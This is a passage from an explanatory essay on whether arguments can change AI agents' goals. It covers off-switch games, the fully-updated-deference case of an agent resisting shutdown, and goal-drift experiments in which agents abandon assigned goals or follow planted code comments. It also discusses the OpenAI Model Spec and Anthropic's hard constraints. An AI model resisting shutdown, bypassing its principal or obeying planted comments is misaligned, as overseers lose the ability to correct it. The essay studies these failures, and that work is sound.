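The last figure assumes that the customer knows what they want and stops the booking exactly when it would be bad for them. Waiting is then better than the next best option by 4. In general, if U is the value of the action to the human, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}

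Here that is 4, the smaller of 5 and 4. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

Waiting has this value only because the customer's decision carries information. If a faulty fuse switched the assistant off half the time at random, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the assistant would do better to book.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. The last column of the table shows what waiting is worth if the customer gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time:

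| Probability that the customer cares mostly about price | Book immediately | Ask a customer who is always right | Ask a customer who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4.55 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.51 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Once the assistant is certain, it has nothing to gain by asking even a perfect customer, and it does worse if it asks a fallible one. It stops asking the fallible customer when its confidence passes about 94 per cent. Sometimes a designer would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

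A designer can't solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because an assistant with no idea what the customer wants won't find anything worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

### What an argument can now change

At the start, it was unclear what the customer could tell an assistant that wanted low fares to correct it. A CIRL assistant believes, to some degree, that the customer would rather save money than sleep. This belief can be false, and the customer can refute it by saying so, by turning down cheap coaches, or by pointing to the €200 they once paid for a berth. The customer can challenge every outcome the assistant pursues in the same way. The assistant resembles the one that looked for cheap fares only because it believed the customer was short of money, but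 its designer has made all its wants depend on such beliefs.

The assistant's aim of serving the customer's preferences is still fixed. A doctor who proves that sleep is good for people gives the assistant no reason to change its booking, unless the proof bears on what the customer wants. A fellow passenger who argues that the assistant should also care about his sleep will succeed only if the customer cares about fellow passengers. Both arguments could persuade an assistant whose rule is to desire whatever it believes to be good.

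The formal model also treats θ as constant. If the customer was thrifty at twenty and likes comfort at forty, the assistant must treat both as evidence about one set of preferences. People may also choose badly while they are still learning how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer the preferences of someone whose choices improve over time. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

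The assistant can also persuade the customer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that an agent might correctly learn that value depends on what a human wants, and then try to make the human easier to satisfy. Its example is a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Similarly, the assistant might find it easier to talk the customer into liking coaches than to find a good train. It has a reason to do this if it judges the result by the preferences the customer will have afterwards, like the hedonistic agent that adopts whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Judging by the customer's present preferences removes that reason, but it also makes the assistant unwilling to follow the customer when they change their mind for good reasons.

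### Agents that learn the wrong thing

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions from what the human does. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows what can happen if a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus. In the example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten is mistakenly programmed to value the action at 2 + 52θ.

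| | True value of the action | Value according to the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the action whatever it believes about θ. It expects the human to make occasional random mistakes, so it can dismiss an order to shut down as one of them. If the human convinced it that θ is 1, it would only prefer the action more strongly. An assistant with the same fault might look for a noisier coach after seeing proof that the customer values sleep.

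Carey's robot has a negative expected value, because the 5 per cent of games in which a faulty robot meets a human with θ = 1 subtract 2.5 from the average, and no game can gain more than 2. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid the situations in which the button works, if it can. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in an agent that has no incentive to remove it. The paper leaves the design of such an agent to later work.

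An agent could also stop deferring without any bug, because it has learned all it can. *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an agent uncertain about its objective has a better option than letting people shut it down. It can keep observing them until it has nothing left to learn, and then pursue the objective it has arrived at. Since it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

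Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the same gap. In their game, the human's decision is the only evidence about the objective, and they warn that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide. Suppose the assistant could read ten years of the customer's diaries and learn for certain whether they care more about price or sleep. Disabling the switch, reading the diaries and then deciding is worth 5, while asking a customer who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth 4.55.

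If the diaries give the right answer, the customer gets the right ticket. But the assistant may only be considering theories that leave something out. Suppose they are all about price and speed. The assistant will read about the customer's sleepless nights, explain them as well as it can in terms of price and speed, and eventually stop expecting to learn more. It will then have no reason to listen when the customer complains about being tired.

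Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's creators, and Yudkowsky discussed this objection in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and has no further use for humans. Russell replied that an AI would reach this point only if its designer had told it from the start that people want paperclips in one of three colours and that nothing else is possible. He added that a small error might not matter much, because an AI whose objective was wrong by 0.1 per cent could still give people at least 99.9 per cent of what a perfect one would, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

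Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that, under any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the agent's best guess at that point would be far from what people value. According to the post, the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, and uncertainty alone doesn't rule out that outcome. Instead of writing down the correct objective, the designer has to supply a starting set of theories that includes it and a reliable way to tell from behaviour which theory is true.

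Russell still considers this progress, because writing an algorithm for square roots is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a list of them. But people's behaviour is hard to interpret even with a good rule. For example, the post's author had spent the day frowning while writing and deleting paragraphs, and asks whether this reveals a preference for doing so.

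### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can undermine the theorem. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 10 per cent chance that she doesn't want the hotel. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is more than about 1.2 per cent.

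In the original game, the argument for deferring is an instance of the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse. Neth points out that obeying an answer is different from learning it. If Alice's answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, Rob expects slightly less than 40 from asking her and obeying. He expects exactly 40 from asking and then deciding for himself, because he would book the hotel even if she said no. An agent can therefore be willing to hear objections and still act on none of them.

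Some agents may not want to hear the objections. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. An agent may also reasonably doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

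One reply is that Rob is right to ignore Alice if she is probably wrong. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell showed that a robot can serve an imperfect human better by acting on the human's underlying preferences than by following every order. Neth accepts that Rob's decision is reasonable if his initial beliefs about Alice are. But the designer made Rob uncertain to avoid having to specify Alice's preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about them may be just as hard. *The Veto Variable* also describes a proposal by Thornley that doesn't rely on uncertainty about the objective. It gives an agent incomplete preferences, so that the agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

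A robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
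|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, she does best to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Even though the assistant shares her preferences exactly, it does better by sometimes not giving her a choice. If it could tell her which code it had, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues find that giving the human more information, or allowing only limited communication, can lead the assistant to defer less often.

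### When the terms of a goal disappear

So far, the assistant has had to learn what the customer wants, but the two have described the world in the same terms. An agent that keeps learning may also have to replace those terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an agent's *ontology* is its model of the world, including the model's states and objects. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear in its model at all. It can no longer tell which states would achieve its goal, though the goal is not obviously impossible or mistaken. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. In a similar example from *Ontology identification*, programmers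 define diamonds for an AI in terms of atomic physics before anyone has discovered nuclear physics.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the agent will have the same sensors whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might then manipulate the readings, for example by warming the thermometer instead of the room.

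His own proposal is to translate the goal. Let U be the utility function over the old states. A mapping, φ, assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of those old states:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summed over the old states *o*

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model be used in place of the other. The agent can predict what an action will do by translating a new state into the old model, making the prediction there, and translating the result back. The closer this prediction is to the one made directly in the new model, the better the translations. The translations should also preserve what the agent expects to see.

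De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the mapping that de Blanc's program found, with rounded probabilities. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the old square 3.

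| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the mapping gives the obvious answer of standing on square E. De Blanc also mentions stopping one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected, though he considers this a stretch.

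The other goal is harder to translate. The designer might have meant the third square from the left, which is now C, or the square next to the right-hand end, which is now D. In a corridor of four squares these were the same place. The mapping selects D, which is one step from the right-hand end, as the old square 3 was, but C is two steps from the left-hand end, as the old square 3 also was. The agent cannot learn which resemblance matters by measuring the corridor. De Blanc's criterion decides by how well the two models predict each other, and a designer who adopts it is making a choice about what to value.

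*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in an old model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in a new one. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that different parts of the world have in common, and the agent must be able to work it out from any one of those parts. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close, because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the gas. In such cases, evidence can largely determine how to translate the concept into the new model. But a designer may care about something that doesn't meet these conditions, such as square 3.

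A CIRL agent could treat the designer's intention as a fact to learn. If the designer explains that the agent was supposed to stand next to the door at the right-hand end, it should go to D. But a designer who believed there were only four squares may never have had a preference between C and D, so the agent would have no preference to discover. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the theorem about free information to cases like this, in which agents refine their own values. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to do better if it refines its values before acting. The agent in the corridor may have a reason to think before it walks to either square, though the theorem doesn't determine which one it should choose.

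This differs from making a vague end more specific, because the old goal seemed definite until the corridor turned out to be longer. It also means that even an agent determined to preserve its final goal can be open to argument. The agent can't protect the goal by refusing to reinterpret it, and someone who argues for D over C isn't asking the agent to give the goal up.

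## Argument and goal change in language-model agents

An agent whose goal is written in ordinary language has to keep interpreting that goal, even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the travel assistant is now a language-model agent, a large language model that uses tools to search timetables and book tickets. Its designer has told it to find the cheapest way to Vienna, and it has to work out whether that includes a coach that arrives after the talk.

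The model receives the designer's instruction, the timetable, the customer's complaints about lost sleep and an email from a coach company as text in a single *context*, which it reads before producing each piece of output. A Jason agent would receive them as messages of different types, so a `tell` would add a belief and an `achieve` would add a goal. A language model's program has no such rule. Everything else that shapes the model's behaviour is in its *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay the same while the model runs. The weights encode facts, such as that Vienna is in Austria, and inclinations, such as a tendency to be helpful.

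Developers label parts of the context. The *system prompt* contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent, and other labels mark messages from users and results from tools. Developers also train models to give some labels priority over others, but this training only creates a tendency, so a model may still follow instructions in a stranger's email over those in its system prompt.

In one way, this makes the assistant easier to argue with than a BDI agent. The assistant's assigned goal is a sentence in the context, and other sentences there can steer the assistant away from it. But a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. If the customer persuades the assistant on Monday to care about sleep, a new conversation on Tuesday starts without that concern, unless the assistant saved a note or the developer trained the model on the first conversation.

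### What would count as a belief or a desire

Michael Smith's way of distinguishing beliefs from desires, by what they tend to do, can still be applied to a system with no separate stores:

| Term | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent relies on a claim when it plans, and stops when it meets good evidence against it | It stops offering the night train after reading that the railway has withdrawn it |
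| Desire | The agent's choices favour an outcome across many situations in which the facts give it no other reason to | It keeps choosing quiet trains, whatever the prompt says about fares |
| Norm | The agent follows a rule because of who issued it, and stops if the issuer withdraws it | It books trains while the employer's rail rule is in force |

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a system as if it had goals when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and they make no claims about its internal states. They measure what an agent buys, because a model's account of its own motives may be wrong.

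An agent's behaviour often has several possible explanations. Suppose the assistant reads that auditors now require all staff to travel by train, and it switches from a flight to a train. It may have switched because of the new information, the auditors' authority, or a trained inclination to obey the law. We can't tell which from the booking alone.

### Language models inside BDI programs

A designer can restore the separation between beliefs and desires by putting the language model inside a BDI program. Agiollo and Omicini reviewed 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI or similar agents, 50 of which use language models. Most of the work concerns beliefs and planning. Only seven papers deal with belief revision, and most of those convert sensor readings into beliefs without resolving conflicts between them. None of the reviewed papers deals with option generation, the step of the control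 loop that computes desires.

Agiollo and Omicini think this is because a model that makes things up could lead the agent to consider irrelevant intentions. They suggest that a model propose options and a symbolic program check them. Many language-model agents already generate options, but implicitly, inside one process that runs from input to action.

In two designs from 2025, by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues, people state goals in ordinary language through a language model, and a symbolic program then selects the plans. Suppose the assistant works this way, and its program lets the model add only beliefs when it reads email. If the coach company writes that sensible travellers go by coach, the model can record that the company recommends coaches, but it can't replace the goal. Keeping beliefs and goals separate in this way depends on the model translating the email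 accurately. If the model instead records that the customer prefers coaches, and a rule generates goals from the customer's preferences, the email still changes the assistant's goals.

A BDI program can also keep a record of reasons. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for such records and connects it both to language models and to a platform that runs agents. The vocabulary is meant to let a program answer questions such as which beliefs motivated a desire, what justifies it, and how it has changed. Someone who refuted the belief that the customer is short of money could then look up every desire that depended on it. An ordinary language-model agent will also produce a reason when asked, but that reason may have played no part in its choice.

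*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts languages that make beliefs and goals explicit, such as 2APL, with PAP, an approach centred on contracts that govern an agent's decisions, including those a language model makes. A contract might let an assistant choose any flight under €150 but require the customer's approval for anything more expensive. An argument could then change which cheap flight the assistant bought, but could not get it to buy an expensive one without that approval.

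### Drifting from an assigned goal

Without a program like this around it, a language-model agent can stray from its goal even if nobody argues against the goal. Arike and colleagues call this *goal drift*. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation made these goals incompatible.

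In one set of runs, the agents received news and messages that favoured the other goal but never instructed them to change. Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing the share of the budget that went into suitable companies with the share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

With an ordinary prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. This suggests that much of the drift came from how the agents read their instructions. The ordinary prompt did not rule out considering the other goal, and a human fund manager told to maximise profits might reasonably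 assume that the owners' environmental concerns still mattered.

The models' trained values probably mattered too. Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show, worked better than blunt demands for a change.

Other runs tested whether an instrumental goal could replace a final one. The system prompt told the agent to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought after up to 64 rounds, or over 90,000 tokens of text. Across the models, agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

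Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the profit-making phase with equally long filler, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They take this as evidence that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call it only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

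A high drift score in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had adopted a new goal. The random strings can't have persuaded it of anything, but an agent that just kept producing nonsense would stop using its trading tools and get the highest possible score.

In the main runs, some agents described their goal differently by the end. GPT-4o mini stated a goal closer to the competing one in a large majority of the runs that combined goal switching with pressure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. However, an agent asked for its goal may infer it from the many profitable trades in its context, much as an observer would.

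### Inheriting another agent's drift

Models improved at this test within about a year. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with newer models and a clearer version of the strong prompt. Over 30 rounds of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, but every newer model kept to its assigned goal of maximising profits, with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason at length before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The instructions and the kind of pressure were the same as before, so the difference was the record of another agent's actions.

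Menon and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the goal without an argument. In one, they replaced profit with emissions in the system prompt after 15 rounds, while the agent still had its earlier trades in its context. In the other, a user's message at the start contradicted the system prompt.

| Model | Takes over from a drifting agent | Someone edits the system prompt | A user contradicts the system prompt |
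|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt every time |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal | Usually follows the user |

A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over a user doesn't predict whether it will resist goal drift. Qwen3-235B was fairly good at putting the system prompt first, but it still copied a drifting agent and missed an authorised change of goal.

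Menon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-235B either didn't notice the edit or chose to carry on as before. Its behaviour resembles goal preservation, but neither explanation requires it to have foreseen a change and acted to prevent it. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. That behaviour is closer to goal preservation, but it concerns values from training, which the goal-drift experiments weren't designed to test.

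Some of the remaining drift again came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini performed imperfectly after a takeover until the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held, and then it followed the goal consistently. Other models invested new money correctly after a change of goal but left the old shares alone. This is hard to describe as persuasion, because the models could identify the right goal and still fail to carry it out.

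A drift score also can't distinguish a mistake from a justified objection. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance, then pressured them to rank by severity of illness instead. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. An agent that decided to put the sickest patients first would have received a worse score, however good its reasons.

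### Appeals to values the model already has

The clearest evidence that content matters comes from a study of coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in sequence and a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. One such rule required the agent to keep users' personal details in exported data to make the data more useful, and the opposite rule required it to remove them for privacy. In some runs, the code contained comments arguing against the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual suggestion to a warning about regulators. The researchers ran each version ten times and checked the finished code for violations.

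When the rule favoured usefulness over privacy, GPT-5 mini never broke it without such comments but broke it almost every time with them. When the rule favoured privacy and the comments favoured usefulness, it almost never broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry for this pair of values, and both models also moved from convenience towards security much more readily than the reverse.

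The pattern wasn't universal. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under pressure, and told the user that it was exporting the data without anonymising it. The study also covers only three pairs of values, all involving privacy or security, so it doesn't establish whether the same thing would happen with other pairs, such as readable code and fast code.

The asymmetry suggests that the comments changed the models' beliefs rather than how they weighed their values. If GPT-5 mini already gave more weight to privacy than to useful data, a comment about regulators only had to convince it that privacy was at stake. The comment would then work like an appeal to self-interest in formal models of persuasion, which relies on desires the listener already has. The agent may also have believed that its employer had received a legal warning since writing the rule, in which case the employer might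 now want it to break the rule.

Either way, the comments could be false. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. An agent that can't check such a claim can be manipulated through good values, such as its concern for security.

Violations also tended to increase over time. When comments urged GPT-5 mini to put security before speed, it went from no violations at the start to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. A second model, which looked for deliberate violations in the agent's messages, found the same rise. A decisive reason in a single comment should have been enough on one reading. The agent read further comments as it worked, some more forceful than others, and could see its own earlier violations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more reasons from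 the effect of repetition or precedent.

### Persuasion about something else

Reasons for one conclusion shouldn't affect how an agent does an unrelated job. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, and call the effect *persuasion propagation*. They asked a model for its view on a controversial question, gave it an argument for the opposite view, and checked its view again immediately and after eight unrelated exchanges. The table shows how often the model changed its stated view and kept the new one, depending on the method of persuasion:

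| Model | No tactic | Logic | Evidence | Authority | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63% | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33% | 42% | 46% | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 72% | 81% | 75% | 66% |

In the first column, GPT-4.1 nano changed its view in about half the trials without any persuasive tactic, and Llama changed its view more often without a tactic than with one. These results make the other columns less impressive. For the other two models, a sense of urgency worked about as well as logic, although urgency is no reason to think a claim is true. These are small models, and their stated views seem too unstable to count as firm beliefs, so a changed answer is poor evidence that an argument convinced them.

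In a separate experiment, mainly with GPT-4.1 nano, the agent then did some programming or web research that had nothing to do with the argument. Jeong and colleagues compared agents that had heard an argument with agents that had had a neutral conversation of the same structure, and with agents that had had no conversation:

| Average | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
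|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time on programming | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues emphasise that persuasion increased research time by 56 per cent compared with the neutral conversation, but the increase is only about 15 per cent compared with no conversation. In all three rows, the neutral conversation moved the average further from where it started than the persuasive one did. Jeong and colleagues conclude that persuasion caused the changes, but these figures fit at least as well with the neutral conversation having had the unusual effect.

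Two further results suggest that persuasion does not explain the changes in later behaviour. Agents behaved much the same afterwards whether or not they had changed their view. Combinations of model personality and tactic that changed agents' views more often did not reliably produce larger changes in later behaviour.

A simpler test did find an effect. Just before the task, Jeong and colleagues inserted text stating that the agent believed a claim, disbelieved it or was neutral. The test included no argument for the claim. Agents assigned the belief made an average of 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those assigned disbelief and 4.3 for neutral agents. The agents assigned the belief searched less thoroughly, but they still did the research they had been asked to do, so their goal stayed the same.

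### Telling an argument from attrition

Suppose the customer sends the assistant ten messages in favour of sleep, and it then books the night train. If a good argument convinced it, the message containing that argument should have the same effect when sent alone in a new conversation. An equally long and confident message with a bad argument should have less effect. If the customer later admits that the argument was based on a mistake, the assistant should reconsider.

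If the messages changed the assistant's goal only through repetition, the tenth should have more effect than the first even if it adds nothing new, and retracting one of them should make little difference. A conversation in which an agent had already booked several night trains might also change the goal as effectively as any argument.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent changes back when someone refutes the argument. Menon and colleagues come closest to isolating attrition, since a record of another agent's drift was enough to make some models drift. Saebo and colleagues show that the content of a message matters, because similar pressure worked much better in one direction than in the other. But the content of a message can persuade an agent without giving it a good reason, as a convincing lie does.

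All four studies also concern goals, rules or opinions that appear in the context, so none shows an argument changing a value encoded in a model's weights. Developers have since released more capable models, so the results are better evidence of how such failures can happen than of how often they happen now.

### Commitments meant to withstand argument

Developers have to decide in advance which commitments a model may reconsider during a conversation. OpenAI sets out its position in the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

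The Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains how firmly the model should hold different parts of the Spec:

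| Part of the Spec | What can override it |
|---|---|
| Root-level principles | No instruction in a conversation, since only the Spec can issue instructions at this level |
| User-level principles | An explicit instruction from the user |
| Guidelines | The context, even without an explicit instruction |

Whether a principle can be overridden depends on who is speaking and at what level, much as in a Jason agent's acceptance test. A user can override a user-level principle without giving a reason, but a stranger has no authority over a root-level principle, however good their argument.

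Arguments and evidence still help a great deal in working out what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains why. As models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new part of the Spec covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. The travel assistant could therefore conclude from the complaints that, by "cheapest", the customer never meant an option that would cause a sleepless night.

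But the Spec distinguishes between predicting a user's decision and making it for them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided not to send it. OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't cancel the coach without asking, even if it has worked out from ten years of diaries that the customer would prefer the train.

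The same approach applies to OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec. If someone convinces a model that one of OpenAI's rules is mistaken, the model should report its disagreement and continue to support oversight, correction and shutdown. The argument can change the model's beliefs and reports, but the rule changes only if OpenAI is also convinced.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. However, the version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one, including an argument it came up with itself. Claude can grant that the argument is interesting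 and still decline. Anthropic accepts that a constraint might be wrong in some situation, but thinks the reliability justifies that risk.

Such firmness can be justified even if some arguments against the rules are sound. Suppose a model is given 1,000 arguments for breaking an important rule, of which one is sound. If it accepts the sound one and 2 per cent of the others, it will break the rule about 21 times and be wrong about 20 of them. A model that judged arguments better would make fewer mistakes, but people who want the rule broken can keep trying until an argument works. A model that always keeps the rule avoids these mistakes, but it also rejects the one sound argument.

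Mowshowitz welcomes the revised Spec's new section on oversight but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also removed sections that asked models to love humanity and be curious, and described the cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style and would have given it a higher priority instead. A model without such values might have less to guide it in cases the rules don't cover, though Saebo and colleagues' results suggest that manipulators can also appeal to strongly held values.

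Mowshowitz also objects to the new Spec combining misaligned goals and errors in execution as failures that originate with the model. The old version listed them separately, and Mowshowitz wants to keep it that way. The goal-drift experiments show that the two can be hard to tell apart. An agent whose fund is full of the wrong shares may have adopted a new goal, or it may know its original goal and have forgotten to sell. Clearer instructions might fix the forgetful agent, but an agent with a new goal could understand them perfectly and still buy the wrong shares.
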